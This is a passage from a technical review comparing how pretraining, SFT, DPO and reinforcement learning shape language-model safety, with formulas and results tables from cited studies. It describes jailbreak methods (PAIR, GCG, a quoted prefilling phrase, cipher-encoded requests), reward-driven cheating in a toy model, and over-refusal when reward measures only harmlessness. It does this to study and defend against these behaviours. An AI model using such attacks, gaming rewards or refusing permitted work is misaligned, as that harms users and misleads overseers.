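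Ordinary preference datasets also contain pairs with wide value gaps, so these pairs don't have to be synthetic, but pairs about other things dilute their effect. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and kept the pairs in which one answer was clearly closer to a given value. They found enough to build a set of 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. DPO on these sets consistently moved OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models towards the chosen value.

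This result is limited evidence that preference training can override SFT, because Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the base models on about 20,000 examples from which they had removed anything relevant to the values they were studying. DPO therefore had no strong tendencies from SFT to undo. The result fits the narrower conclusion that preference training can set a trait when its data are about that trait and SFT has not already set it.

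### The same RL earns fewer points after good SFT

Even with a perfect reward for harmlessness, reinforcement learning would look less impressive after good SFT. The reason lies in the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, let π₀(*y*) be the SFT model's probability of giving answer *y*, π(*y*) the trained model's probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

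$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To find the best possible π, define a candidate that multiplies each of the SFT model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β ln *Z*, which is also the identity that lets DPO do without a separate reward model. Putting this into the objective makes π₀ cancel:

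$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π\*. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same, so π\* is the best policy. At its optimum, RLHF reweights the SFT model's behaviour rather than replacing it.

Now suppose that every harmless answer scores Δ points higher than every harmful one. If *h*₀ is the SFT model's chance of giving a harmful answer and *h* the chance after RLHF, then

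$$\frac{h}{1-h}=e^{-\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}$$

With a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5, the odds of a harmful answer fall by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, wherever they started. The change in percentage points depends heavily on the start:

| Unsafe rate after SFT | Unsafe rate after RLHF | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.3% | 31.7 |
| 4% | 0.6% | 3.4 |

The reward, the penalty and the amount of optimization are the same in both rows. RLHF removes a slightly larger fraction of the harmful answers in the second row, but it lowers the harmful-answer rate by about a ninth as many points as in the first, because SFT left so few harmful answers to remove.

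This affects the shares of credit in earlier sections. Suppose a model's unsafe rate falls from 40% to 4% in SFT and then to 0.6% in RLHF. SFT accounts for 91% of the drop in percentage points, but 58% if the drop is measured by the logarithm of the odds, which gives equal weight to cutting the odds by equal factors. If RLHF had come first and SFT had then cut the odds by the same factor of 16, RLHF would have accounted for 80% of the percentage-point drop. Percentage points are useful for counting harmful answers, but someone comparing how effective two methods are should probably look at the odds too.

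### Where the simple calculation breaks down

The formula applies to each prompt separately, and the same average can come from very different situations. An unsafe rate of 4% might mean that every harmful request has a 4% chance of getting a harmful answer. Or the model might be reliably safe on 96% of the requests and give a harmful answer to the other 4% almost every time. In the second case, the overall rate would barely fall below 4%, because dividing the odds by 7.4 lowers a 99% chance only to 93%. The OLMo 3 checkpoint tests took only one answer to each prompt, so their results are consistent with either case.

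Real rewards are not uniform either. If the reward model gives half of the harmful answers the same score as harmless ones, the same RLHF lowers the rate from 4% to only 2.3%. This problem is likely to be worse after SFT, since the remaining harmful answers may be the ones that the developer's guidelines and annotators also miss.

A smaller β lets π\* differ more from the SFT model. As β approaches zero, π\* puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, even if the SFT model rarely gave them, as long as their probability was above zero. The formula therefore does not limit gains like that of OLMo 3.1 Think, whose reinforcement learning had no KL penalty.

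When Bhatia and colleagues varied the penalty in PPO, a larger β kept opinions closer to the SFT model's, as the formula implies. But the penalty can't easily explain why PPO changed opinions so little in their main experiment. β was 0.05 there, so if the reward model scored one stance 1 point higher than the other, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring stance by *e*²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Unless the reward model scored the two stances almost equally, training must have stopped far short of the optimum.

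DPO has the same optimum as the objective above, so a smaller β should allow more drift from the reference model, and practitioners normally read the setting this way. Bhatia and colleagues instead write that a smaller β led to less drift because the model stayed closer to the reference model, and they cite an experiment in which they varied β as confirmation. A short run could show less drift with a smaller β, since the DPO gradient starts out proportional to β, but optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients and would cancel most of that effect. The paper's sentence may have the direction reversed, so it is not a reliable guide to setting β.

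A KL penalty can also be added to SFT, so its effect can be separated from the rest of reinforcement learning. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) did this when adapting finished assistants to new tasks. Ordinary SFT changed some of the models' alignment-related behaviour, RLVR largely preserved it, and SFT with the penalty fell in between. Staying close to the starting model therefore seems to explain only part of the difference between the methods. The result is also a reason not to prefer SFT in every case, since it can disturb good behaviour as easily as it teaches it.

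### When two behaviours earn the same reward

When RLHF uses a KL penalty, two answers that earn the same reward have the same relative odds at the optimum as they had in the SFT model. If the SFT model is three times as likely to give one as the other, the optimal RLHF model is too. Geodesic's toy model, mentioned in the discussion of Gemini, has no KL penalty, so the more common behaviour becomes even more likely relative to the other.

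Each of the three outcomes (the equally rewarded *a* and *b*, and failure) has a number θ, and the outcome's probability π is proportional to *e*^θ. Training changes each θ at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where *r̄* is the average reward. The push on a behaviour is thus the product of how often the model tries it and how much better than average it does. For *a* and *b* the second factor is identical, so whichever the model tries more often gets the bigger push.

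It follows that *a* stays ahead of *b*. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities is θ for *a* minus θ for *b*, and it grows whenever *a* is more likely and the model still sometimes fails. For *b* to catch up, this difference would have to shrink to zero, which it can't do while *a* is ahead.

The effect can be large. Suppose the reward treats *a* and *b* equally, and a model starts with a 30% chance of *a*, a 10% chance of *b* and a 60% chance of failing. By the time training has reduced failures to 1%, the update rule gives about 95% for *a* and 4% for *b*, so the ratio between them has grown from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

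Real training estimates these updates from a limited number of sampled answers, so chance affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with *a* and *b* equally likely often ended up favouring one of them, depending on which the model sampled first. Larger batches and smaller steps made the outcomes more alike.

Geodesic also applies the model to motives. Two motives can produce the same good behaviour on the training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere. In the simulations, the reward curves were identical whichever motive was more common at the start, but only the runs that began with mostly good motives behaved well in new situations. If something like this happens in language models, a developer could not tell from a smooth reinforcement learning run whether the model would be safe in new situations, and SFT would already have determined whether it was.

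That condition is uncertain, because the toy model has only one task, while the harmful requests in a safety test may look nothing like the mathematics problems in an RLVR run. Geodesic lists whether traits persist on prompts that the training doesn't cover as an open question.

### When enough training overrides the start

If the rewards differ even slightly, a good starting point only delays the behaviour that earns more reward. In Geodesic's example, where cheating earns more reward than honest work, idealised training eventually converges on cheating from any starting point where cheating has some chance of occurring. But the delay can be very long. With only these two behaviours, the odds of cheating grow at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current probability of cheating. That rate is 25 times lower at 1% than at 50%. Cheating that starts at 0.1% takes about nine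 times as long to become the majority behaviour as cheating that starts at 1%.

So SFT can likewise protect a model through a short reinforcement learning run but not a longer one. Anyone who compared models only at the end of the short run would wrongly conclude that the effect of SFT lasts. SFT can also delay good behaviour. If the SFT model almost never refuses harmful requests, reinforcement learning may take a long time to increase refusals, even when refusing earns more reward.

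Reinforcement learning (RL) may also never teach a model a useful behavior that it rarely tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied a model that had to decide when to stop trying a key, which usually works, and switch to a hammer. When the model had learned to switch at the right moments before RL, RL made its choices more decisive and brought its reward close to the maximum. When it hardly ever switched, RL cut the already small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half. The model kept getting rewards for the key and tried the hammer too rarely to learn its value.

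This is another possible explanation for PPO's odd results on opinions. A model fine-tuned on WildChat mostly gives neutral answers, and PPO trains on the model's own answers, so few of them would express the stance PPO was supposed to encourage. Fine-tuning on Alpaca made the model more likely to take sides, which gave PPO some of those answers to reward. DPO doesn't have this problem because it trains on answers that another model had already written. Bhatia and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but counting how often each SFT model produced the preferred stance would be an easy first step.

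A common behaviour doesn't always displace the others, though. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models that had already learned more than one style of mathematical reasoning, and varied the mix of problems in the reinforcement learning data. Afterwards, the share of each style closely matched the share of problems it suited. The apparent amplification came from the model learning which style to use on which problem. For harmlessness, this suggests that reinforcement learning can help a model distinguish requests it should answer from those it should refuse, provided that the SFT model can already do both and the training prompts include requests for which refusing earns the higher reward.

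## Safe RLHF and reasoning models: when reinforcement learning adds most

After good SFT, reinforcement learning has few harmful answers left to remove. If SFT has barely addressed harm and the reward measures it, reinforcement learning can produce nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started with a model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts and reduced the rate to 2.45% without a round of SFT on safety data. This result is the best evidence against a general rule that SFT matters most.

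### How Safe RLHF works

The starting model was Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples to follow instructions, harmful or not. Dai and colleagues chose it partly because it gave both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt.

Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can rank higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

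The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The cost model's loss has an extra term, based on the safety labels, that pushes the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. In an ordinary preference model, which only ranks answers, a score of zero has no particular meaning.

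Reinforcement learning can then maximize helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. Let *J_R* be the average reward and *J_C* the average cost plus a constant that sets how strict the limit is. The aim is to make *J_R* as large as possible while keeping *J_C* at or below zero, which Dai and colleagues turn into

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how heavily training penalizes harm. Training alternates between updating the model's weights θ and updating λ. It raises λ while the answers are too harmful on average and lowers it once they are within the limit, which gives the model more room to become helpful. (Llama 2-Chat's training also used separate reward models, but switched between them by a fixed rule.) Because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others.

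### Three rounds from Alpaca

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times. In each round they collected answers from the current model, trained new reward and cost models, and ran reinforcement learning. From the second round on, they also attacked the model themselves and added the prompts that had exposed new weaknesses.

Safe RLHF states the harmful-answer rate for Alpaca and for the final model, but shows the two rates in between only in a graph. According to its description of the cost scores, the first round made the answers appreciably safer and the second reduced harmful content further. By the third round, the model was already safe enough that training mostly made it more helpful.

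The drop from 53.08% to 2.45% cuts the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of 45. Alpaca's poor starting point makes the drop in percentage points look more impressive, but the reduction in odds is still large. Human judges also rated the final model 238 Elo points more harmless than Alpaca and 364 points more helpful, so it can't have become safe just by refusing everything.

Dai and colleagues also tried two other kinds of RLHF, and neither worked as well as Safe RLHF. Training on a single overall preference, using answers from the first round, improved helpfulness notably but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. The second method subtracted the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than the adjustable λ.

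Supervised training continued during reinforcement learning, through an extra loss on the Alpaca data. Those data probably didn't cause the gain, since the model was still harmful after it was first trained on them. The experiment didn't include a version of Alpaca given good SFT on safety, which might have improved just as much. It therefore shows that a large gain is possible without SFT on safety, but not that reinforcement learning is the better method.

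### When the same approach changed nothing

Three years later, Pang, Hao and colleagues (*Beyond Refusal Patterns*, 2026) trained a model with PKU-SafeRLHF, the same project's public data and code. The average attack success rate rose slightly, from 37.19% to 37.40%. Ordinary SFT on general conversations and 240 refusals lowered it to 22.20%. The researchers' own method, SFT on answers written in the character of a kind and honest person, lowered it to 18.83%.

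The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Pang and colleagues used 1% of the dataset and trained for under four minutes on four GPUs. They describe the setting as constrained, and it hardly tests what three full rounds can do.

The starting model was also very different. LRC-4B learned from an assistant that had already been through instruction tuning, and it seems to have inherited some of that assistant's caution. It gave harmful answers only 10% to 15% of the time on three sets of plain harmful requests. On two sets that used jailbreaks to make such requests, the rates were 77% and 70%, so jailbreaks accounted for about four fifths of the 37% average. SFT nearly eliminated harmful answers to the plain requests but only reduced the jailbreak rates to 51% and 60%.

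SFT had another advantage because it trained on refusals to questions from two of the sources used in the tests, although Pang and colleagues held out the test questions themselves. The PKU-SafeRLHF run included no training on questions from those sources.

The short run did, however, make the model more vulnerable to a prefilling attack, in which the researchers started its answer with "Sure! Here is the answer you requested:". The attack's success rate rose from 24.72% to 52.44% after the reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that λ had too little time to rise, so the run rewarded helpfulness before the penalty on harm took effect. Pang and colleagues didn't test this, which would require a longer run on the same model.

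### Deliberative alignment

Training can also shape how reasoning models reason about a harmful request before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for o1, an early reasoning model.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. It adds the relevant safety rules to a prompt, has a model reason through the request, and filters the results using a reward model with access to the rules. It then removes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the helpful model on the reasoning and answers that passed the filter. This resembles the context distillation Meta used for Llama 2-Chat, but the model also learns to recall the rules and reason about them. During reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the fine-tuned model's answers.

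In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

The finished o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and refused fewer harmless prompts. Those models differ from o1 in far more than safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much SFT and reinforcement learning each contributed. OpenAI says SFT provides "a strong prior for safe reasoning" and reinforcement learning teaches the model to use its reasoning more effectively. Even if that is right, both stages rely on the same reward model's safety judgments, because it was also used to select the SFT data. Pretraining may matter too, since *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*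 (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model.

### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from the same start

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison. They took Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small assistant that doesn't reason before answering, and gave it a light round of SFT on about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek R1 reasoning about harmful prompts. They then trained several versions of the resulting model with the same prompts and similar amounts of computing power.

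The SFT version learned to reproduce eight R1 answers to each prompt. The DPO version learned from pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked. The reinforcement learning version, called TARS, generated its own reasoning and answers. On harmful prompts, its reward came from a moderation tool that scores how harmful the final answer is. On harmless prompts, it came from a model that scores helpfulness. Another version used reinforcement learning without reasoning.

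Kim and colleagues then attacked the models with four jailbreak methods and measured how often they answered the harmless XSTest prompts. They repeated the training with the share of harmful prompts set at five levels between 10% and 90%, to measure each method's trade-off between safety and helpfulness. TARS had the best trade-off. Reinforcement learning without reasoning came next, ahead of SFT with reasoning. A larger share of harmful prompts made the reinforcement learning models safer and more prone to refuse, but had little effect on the safety of the SFT and DPO models. The light SFT at the start had improved safety only slightly and mainly made the model more willing to answer.

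Most of these results appear only in graphs, but the paper gives some figures for the versions trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. In the PAIR attack, another model keeps rewording the request until it works. Among answers in the proper format, PAIR succeeded in 27.0% of those from the SFT model and 5.6% of those from TARS. GCG, which uses the model's weights to find text that breaks its defences, succeeded in 17.3% for the SFT model and 7.2% for TARS. The order of the other methods depends on the attack. SFT with reasoning was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning under GCG, but less safe under PAIR.

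This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a lot after a little SFT. It is weaker evidence about SFT in general, because TARS used a reward that measured harm directly, while the SFT model could only be as safe as the R1 answers it copied. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) likewise found that SFT on safe answers taken directly from R1 did little to make reasoning models safer. SFT on better answers might have narrowed the gap with TARS.

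### How much depends on the SFT data

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, tried three SFT datasets made for the safety of reasoning models. They trained two models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that had learned to reason from R1's answers and Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. They also tried a preference method, contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), on one of the datasets, and reinforcement learning on the prompts from another. The reinforcement learning started from the original models, not from the versions that had been through safety SFT. Both safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer:

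| Safety training | R1-distilled Qwen 7B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| CPO on R2D-R1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

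Reinforcement learning had the highest safety score in every column. Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT alone isn't enough for robust safety, but SFT on STAR-1 achieved most of reinforcement learning's gain. On the first model, it achieved 95% of the gain on AttaQ and about 80% on AIR-Bench. On Qwen3-8B, it achieved around 60% on both. Choosing SafeChain instead of STAR-1 reduced safety far more than choosing SFT instead of reinforcement learning, and it made Qwen3-8B much less safe than it was with no safety training.

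Jia and colleagues suspect that SafeChain's developers filtered its answers less strictly. A dataset must also suit the model. STAR-1 consists of answers from R1, and SFT on it raised the R1-distilled model's AttaQ score by 0.39 but raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02. Granite started out safer, which left less room for improvement, but it also ended with a lower score than the R1-distilled model.

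The tests can't show whether reinforcement learning made the models safer or just more likely to refuse. AIR-Bench measures refusals of risky requests and AttaQ consists of adversarial questions, so neither tests for over-refusal. The models kept their mathematical ability after reinforcement learning, and the R1-distilled one improved from 46.3% to 49.5% on the AIME 2024 competition problems, but a model can be good at mathematics and still refuse harmless requests.

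SFT can also train a model on its own answers, which is one of reinforcement learning's advantages. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a reasoning model towards refusal, has it write its own safety reasoning, and then trains it on the results. On Qwen3-0.6B, this gave better safety than GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that TARS used, with similar reasoning ability and much less training time. Some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage over SFT may therefore come from training on the model's own answers.

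### When SFT removes existing safeguards

SafeChain was meant to improve safety, but developers also use SFT to teach finished assistants to reason, and this can undo their harmlessness. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,418 harmful prompts before and after training them on mathematics or code with either SFT or RLVR. On average, SFT raised the share of harmful answers by 24.75 percentage points and RLVR lowered it by 3.2.

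The second average hides a good deal of variation. The paper gives a rate for each model on each of its five sets of prompts, and weighting these by the number of prompts gives the following overall rates:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
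| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

RLVR's slight average improvement comes entirely from the mathematics model, which started out so unsafe that it had plenty of room to improve. The other four RLVR models became slightly more harmful, but RLVR did much less damage than SFT. In the last three rows, which give the fairest comparison because they share a starting model, RLVR raised harmfulness by 4 points, and the two SFT runs raised it by 15 and 34.

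The tests included only two SFT models, and the gap between them again suggests that the data matter as much as the method. The tests also left out the usual chat format and started every answer with "Let's think step by step", which may have made all the models less likely to refuse. The general pattern matches the finding in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* that RLVR preserves an assistant's existing behaviour better than SFT does.

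Cho and colleagues offer an explanation based on the formula for the optimal policy in the previous section. Suppose the model can follow various lines of reasoning on a prompt. Let *g* be the chance that a given line earns the reward, *s* the chance that it is safe, and *w* = *e*^(*g*/β) the factor by which training multiplies its probability. If *s*₀ is the average safety before training and *s*\* the average at the optimum, then

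$$s^*-s_0=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathrm{E}[w]}$$

where both terms on the right refer to the starting model. If safe lines of reasoning are no more or less likely to earn the reward than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. SFT has no such protection, because it pulls the model towards the example answers whatever the model did before.

However, this formula, like the one it builds on, treats each prompt separately. In a real model all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can change the answer to a request for a bomb recipe in ways the formula doesn't cover. Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit on how much the chance of a safe answer can change when safety and reward are related, but it can be too loose to be useful. For a model that solves 20% of its problems and trains with a very small β, the limit is 2, even though no probability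 can change by more than 1.

### Where reinforcement learning has most to work with

Reinforcement learning produced large gains in models that still gave many unsafe answers, such as Alpaca and the lightly tuned Qwen in the TARS experiments. The model must also sometimes give safe answers for the reward to reinforce.

GRPO shows why. It samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If all the answers get the same score, the reward has no effect on that prompt. TARS used groups of eight. If the model answers a prompt safely half the time, 99% of groups will contain both safe and harmful answers. If it answers safely 99% or 1% of the time, only about 8% will. At 1%, the reward can still favour the less harmful of eight harmful answers, but there is rarely a safe one to reinforce. Alpaca gave both kinds of answer to the same prompt, so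 it was close to an ideal starting point.

SFT can therefore help or hinder the reinforcement learning that follows. Kim and colleagues replaced the light SFT with a heavier version that used about three times the learning rate and twice as many passes through the data. The model's answers became less varied, and reinforcement learning then produced a worse trade-off between safety and refusals. Comparing checkpoints in such a pipeline might show a bigger gain from heavier SFT, even though it made the finished model worse.

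Prompts stop being useful for training once the model answers them safely every time. Dai and colleagues therefore adjusted the mix of prompts in each round, and Kim and colleagues attacked their SFT model to find prompts it still handled badly.

The reward also has to measure harm. OLMo 3.1 Think became safer without such a reward, but the RL-Zero models, whose rewards also ignored harm, became safer in some cases and less safe in others. If the reward measures only harmlessness, a model can get the maximum score by refusing everything. In Kim and colleagues' early runs on harmful prompts only, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers became very short, and the model began refusing harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts with a separate reward for helpfulness prevented this, and adding harmless prompts that look dangerous reduced refusals further without making the model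 less safe.

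## Safety-filtered and alignment-focused pretraining: what the first stage contributes

SFT and preference training start from a model that has already learned a lot about crime, poisons and insults, as well as laws and good manners. A model can't refuse to help with a scam unless it can recognise one, and it learns most of what it needs for that, including why people object to scams, in pretraining. To measure how much pretraining adds to harmlessness, researchers have to change the pretraining data and keep the later training the same. The Gemini comparison can't be used to measure this because it has no score for the pretrained model alone.

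Korbak, Shi and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using models with only 124 million parameters. A classifier scored each sentence of the training text for toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. When the researchers then prompted it with the "good" marker, its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. Adding the markers only for the last half or last tenth of training usually worked much less well. The researchers suggested that a model learns good behaviour more easily than it forgets bad behaviour. They didn't compare the method with RLHF, and their models were far too small to be useful assistants. Later projects adopted the idea of labelling harmful text instead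 of deleting it.

### Rewriting harmful web pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied this idea and several others to a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They used automatic classifiers to score web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5, and handled each page according to its score.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored between 1 and 3 to keep the facts and explain the harm. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles in the style of an educational website, which they call moral education.

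The last measure was a harm tag, a marker that the researchers inserted at random points in harmful text. A model trained on this text learns to predict the tag when the text is harmful. While the model writes, a method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by the tag.

All the models then went through SFT on general conversations and on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two of the safety datasets used for OLMo 3. None of them had preference training. The models with harm tags also got some tagged examples during SFT, so their later training differed slightly from that of the other models.

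### What harmless fine-tuning undoes

After SFT, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models once more on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that have nothing to do with safety. These are the attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer:

| Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
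| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| *Gap between the first two rows* | *15.3 points* | *0.9 points* | *15.8 points* |

One reader used these figures to criticise the paper, and they match its graph. The paper's text says the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled after the mathematics training, when it actually rose 24-fold. The text also calls the increase for the safety-pretrained models marginal, though without SafeBeam the rate rose by 22 points.

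The pretraining data made little difference straight after SFT but a much larger one after the mathematics training, so testing the models only after SFT would understate its effect. SFT lowered the standard model's rate by 42.5 points, while changing the pretraining data lowered the rate after SFT by only 0.9. After the mathematics training, most of SFT's effect had gone and the pretraining data made a difference of 15.8 points.

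Safety pretraining had a steadier effect on the odds of a harmful answer, cutting them by a factor of 2.0 before SFT, 2.3 after it and 2.1 after the mathematics training. Its contribution therefore persisted through SFT. The reduction in percentage points was small at that stage because few harmful answers were left to prevent, as with RLHF after good SFT. The factor of 2.3 is the least certain because it depends on very low rates.

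Measured in odds, the results also weaken the paper's claim that safety pretraining makes a model more resistant to later fine-tuning. The mathematics training multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 39 for the standard model and by 42 for the safety-pretrained one. These increases are proportionally similar, so the safety-pretrained model ended up safer because it had started out safer.

Dividing the last column by the first leads to a similar conclusion, with the standard model returning to 88% of its original rate and the safety-pretrained model to 80%. These percentages are rough because the base models had to continue a harmful text, while the later versions answered harmful requests.

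Later training on school mathematics can undo a model's safety training. A 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, which Maini and colleagues cite, may explain why. It found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If a model is harmless mostly because it tends to open with a refusal, training it to begin with the solution may be enough to remove that habit. The model would still have the knowledge from pretraining that it needs to give a harmful answer.

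The size of the loss may not carry over to larger assistants, since this model was small and its safety training consisted of SFT alone. Cho and colleagues found smaller losses when a much larger Qwen assistant went through SFT on reasoning data. But any developer who releases a model's weights still faces the risk, because other people will fine-tune the model for their own purposes. A modest safety gain from pretraining may be more useful to that developer than a large one from SFT if only the pretraining gain survives this fine-tuning.

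### Why filtering alone made things worse

Maini and colleagues also added their changes to the pretraining data one at a time. They measured the attack success rate after the mathematics training and without SafeBeam:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rephrased pages added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
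| With moral education added | 23.0% |

Training only on safe pages gave the worst result. The researchers suggest this is because a model that never encounters harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result supports the view that the later stages depend on knowledge of harm from pretraining, although a five-point difference between two models is not strong evidence.

The refusal dialogues and moral education together account for 10.6 of the 15.8 points gained over unfiltered data. (The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but its graph shows a drop of only 2.1 points at that step.) The refusal dialogues look much like SFT examples, and the moral education articles are based on them. Much of the gain attributed to pretraining therefore comes from teaching refusals earlier. The experiment is less informative about how much harmlessness a model gets from ordinary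 web text.

Maini and colleagues report an overall reduction from 38.8% to 8.4% in the abstract of the published version. SafeBeam accounts for nearly half of that reduction. It depends partly on training, because it needs a model that has learned the harm tag, but a developer who released only the weights couldn't make other people use it.

The tag seems to work better when the model learns it in pretraining. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 30% when the researchers introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when it was in the pretraining data. But the model pretrained with the tag also seems to have been trained on the rephrased pages and refusals, so the timing of the tag probably explains only part of the gap.

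These changes had little effect on general ability. The average score on nine standard benchmarks was 42.8% with unfiltered data and 42.9% with all the changes except the tag. The safety-pretrained model also didn't refuse more of 300 harmless prompts that sound harmful, though the paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal.

### When to introduce the safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested when to add refusals to pretraining, using the same kind of 1.7-billion-parameter model and the same safety data. They pretrained four models on 600 billion tokens each. Three received the safety data, one from the start, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%. The latter two trained only on safe pages before receiving it, and the fourth model trained only on safe pages throughout.

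The best starting point depended on the test and on whether the model used SafeBeam:

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful prompts, after SFT | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful prompts, after mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| GCG jailbreaks | Little difference | 20% or 60% |
| Harmless requests answered | 0% or 20%, slightly | Later starts, slightly |

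With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four, which agrees with the earlier result on filtering.

SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because the model has longer to learn which text the harm tag goes with. In line with this, a simple classifier using the model's internal activations best separated safe from harmful text when the tags had been there from the beginning. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that the model may learn safety lessons better once it has a general understanding of language, but they didn't test this.

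A later start also means less safety data, so the experiment varies two things at once. The researchers point out that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone can't explain the results. But the best amount could lie in the middle, and a start at 20% might work best because of how much safety data it allows. A better experiment would give every model the same number of safety tokens and change only their position. The results are a reason to include safety data before the last part of pretraining, but they don't establish an ideal starting point.

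### Documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

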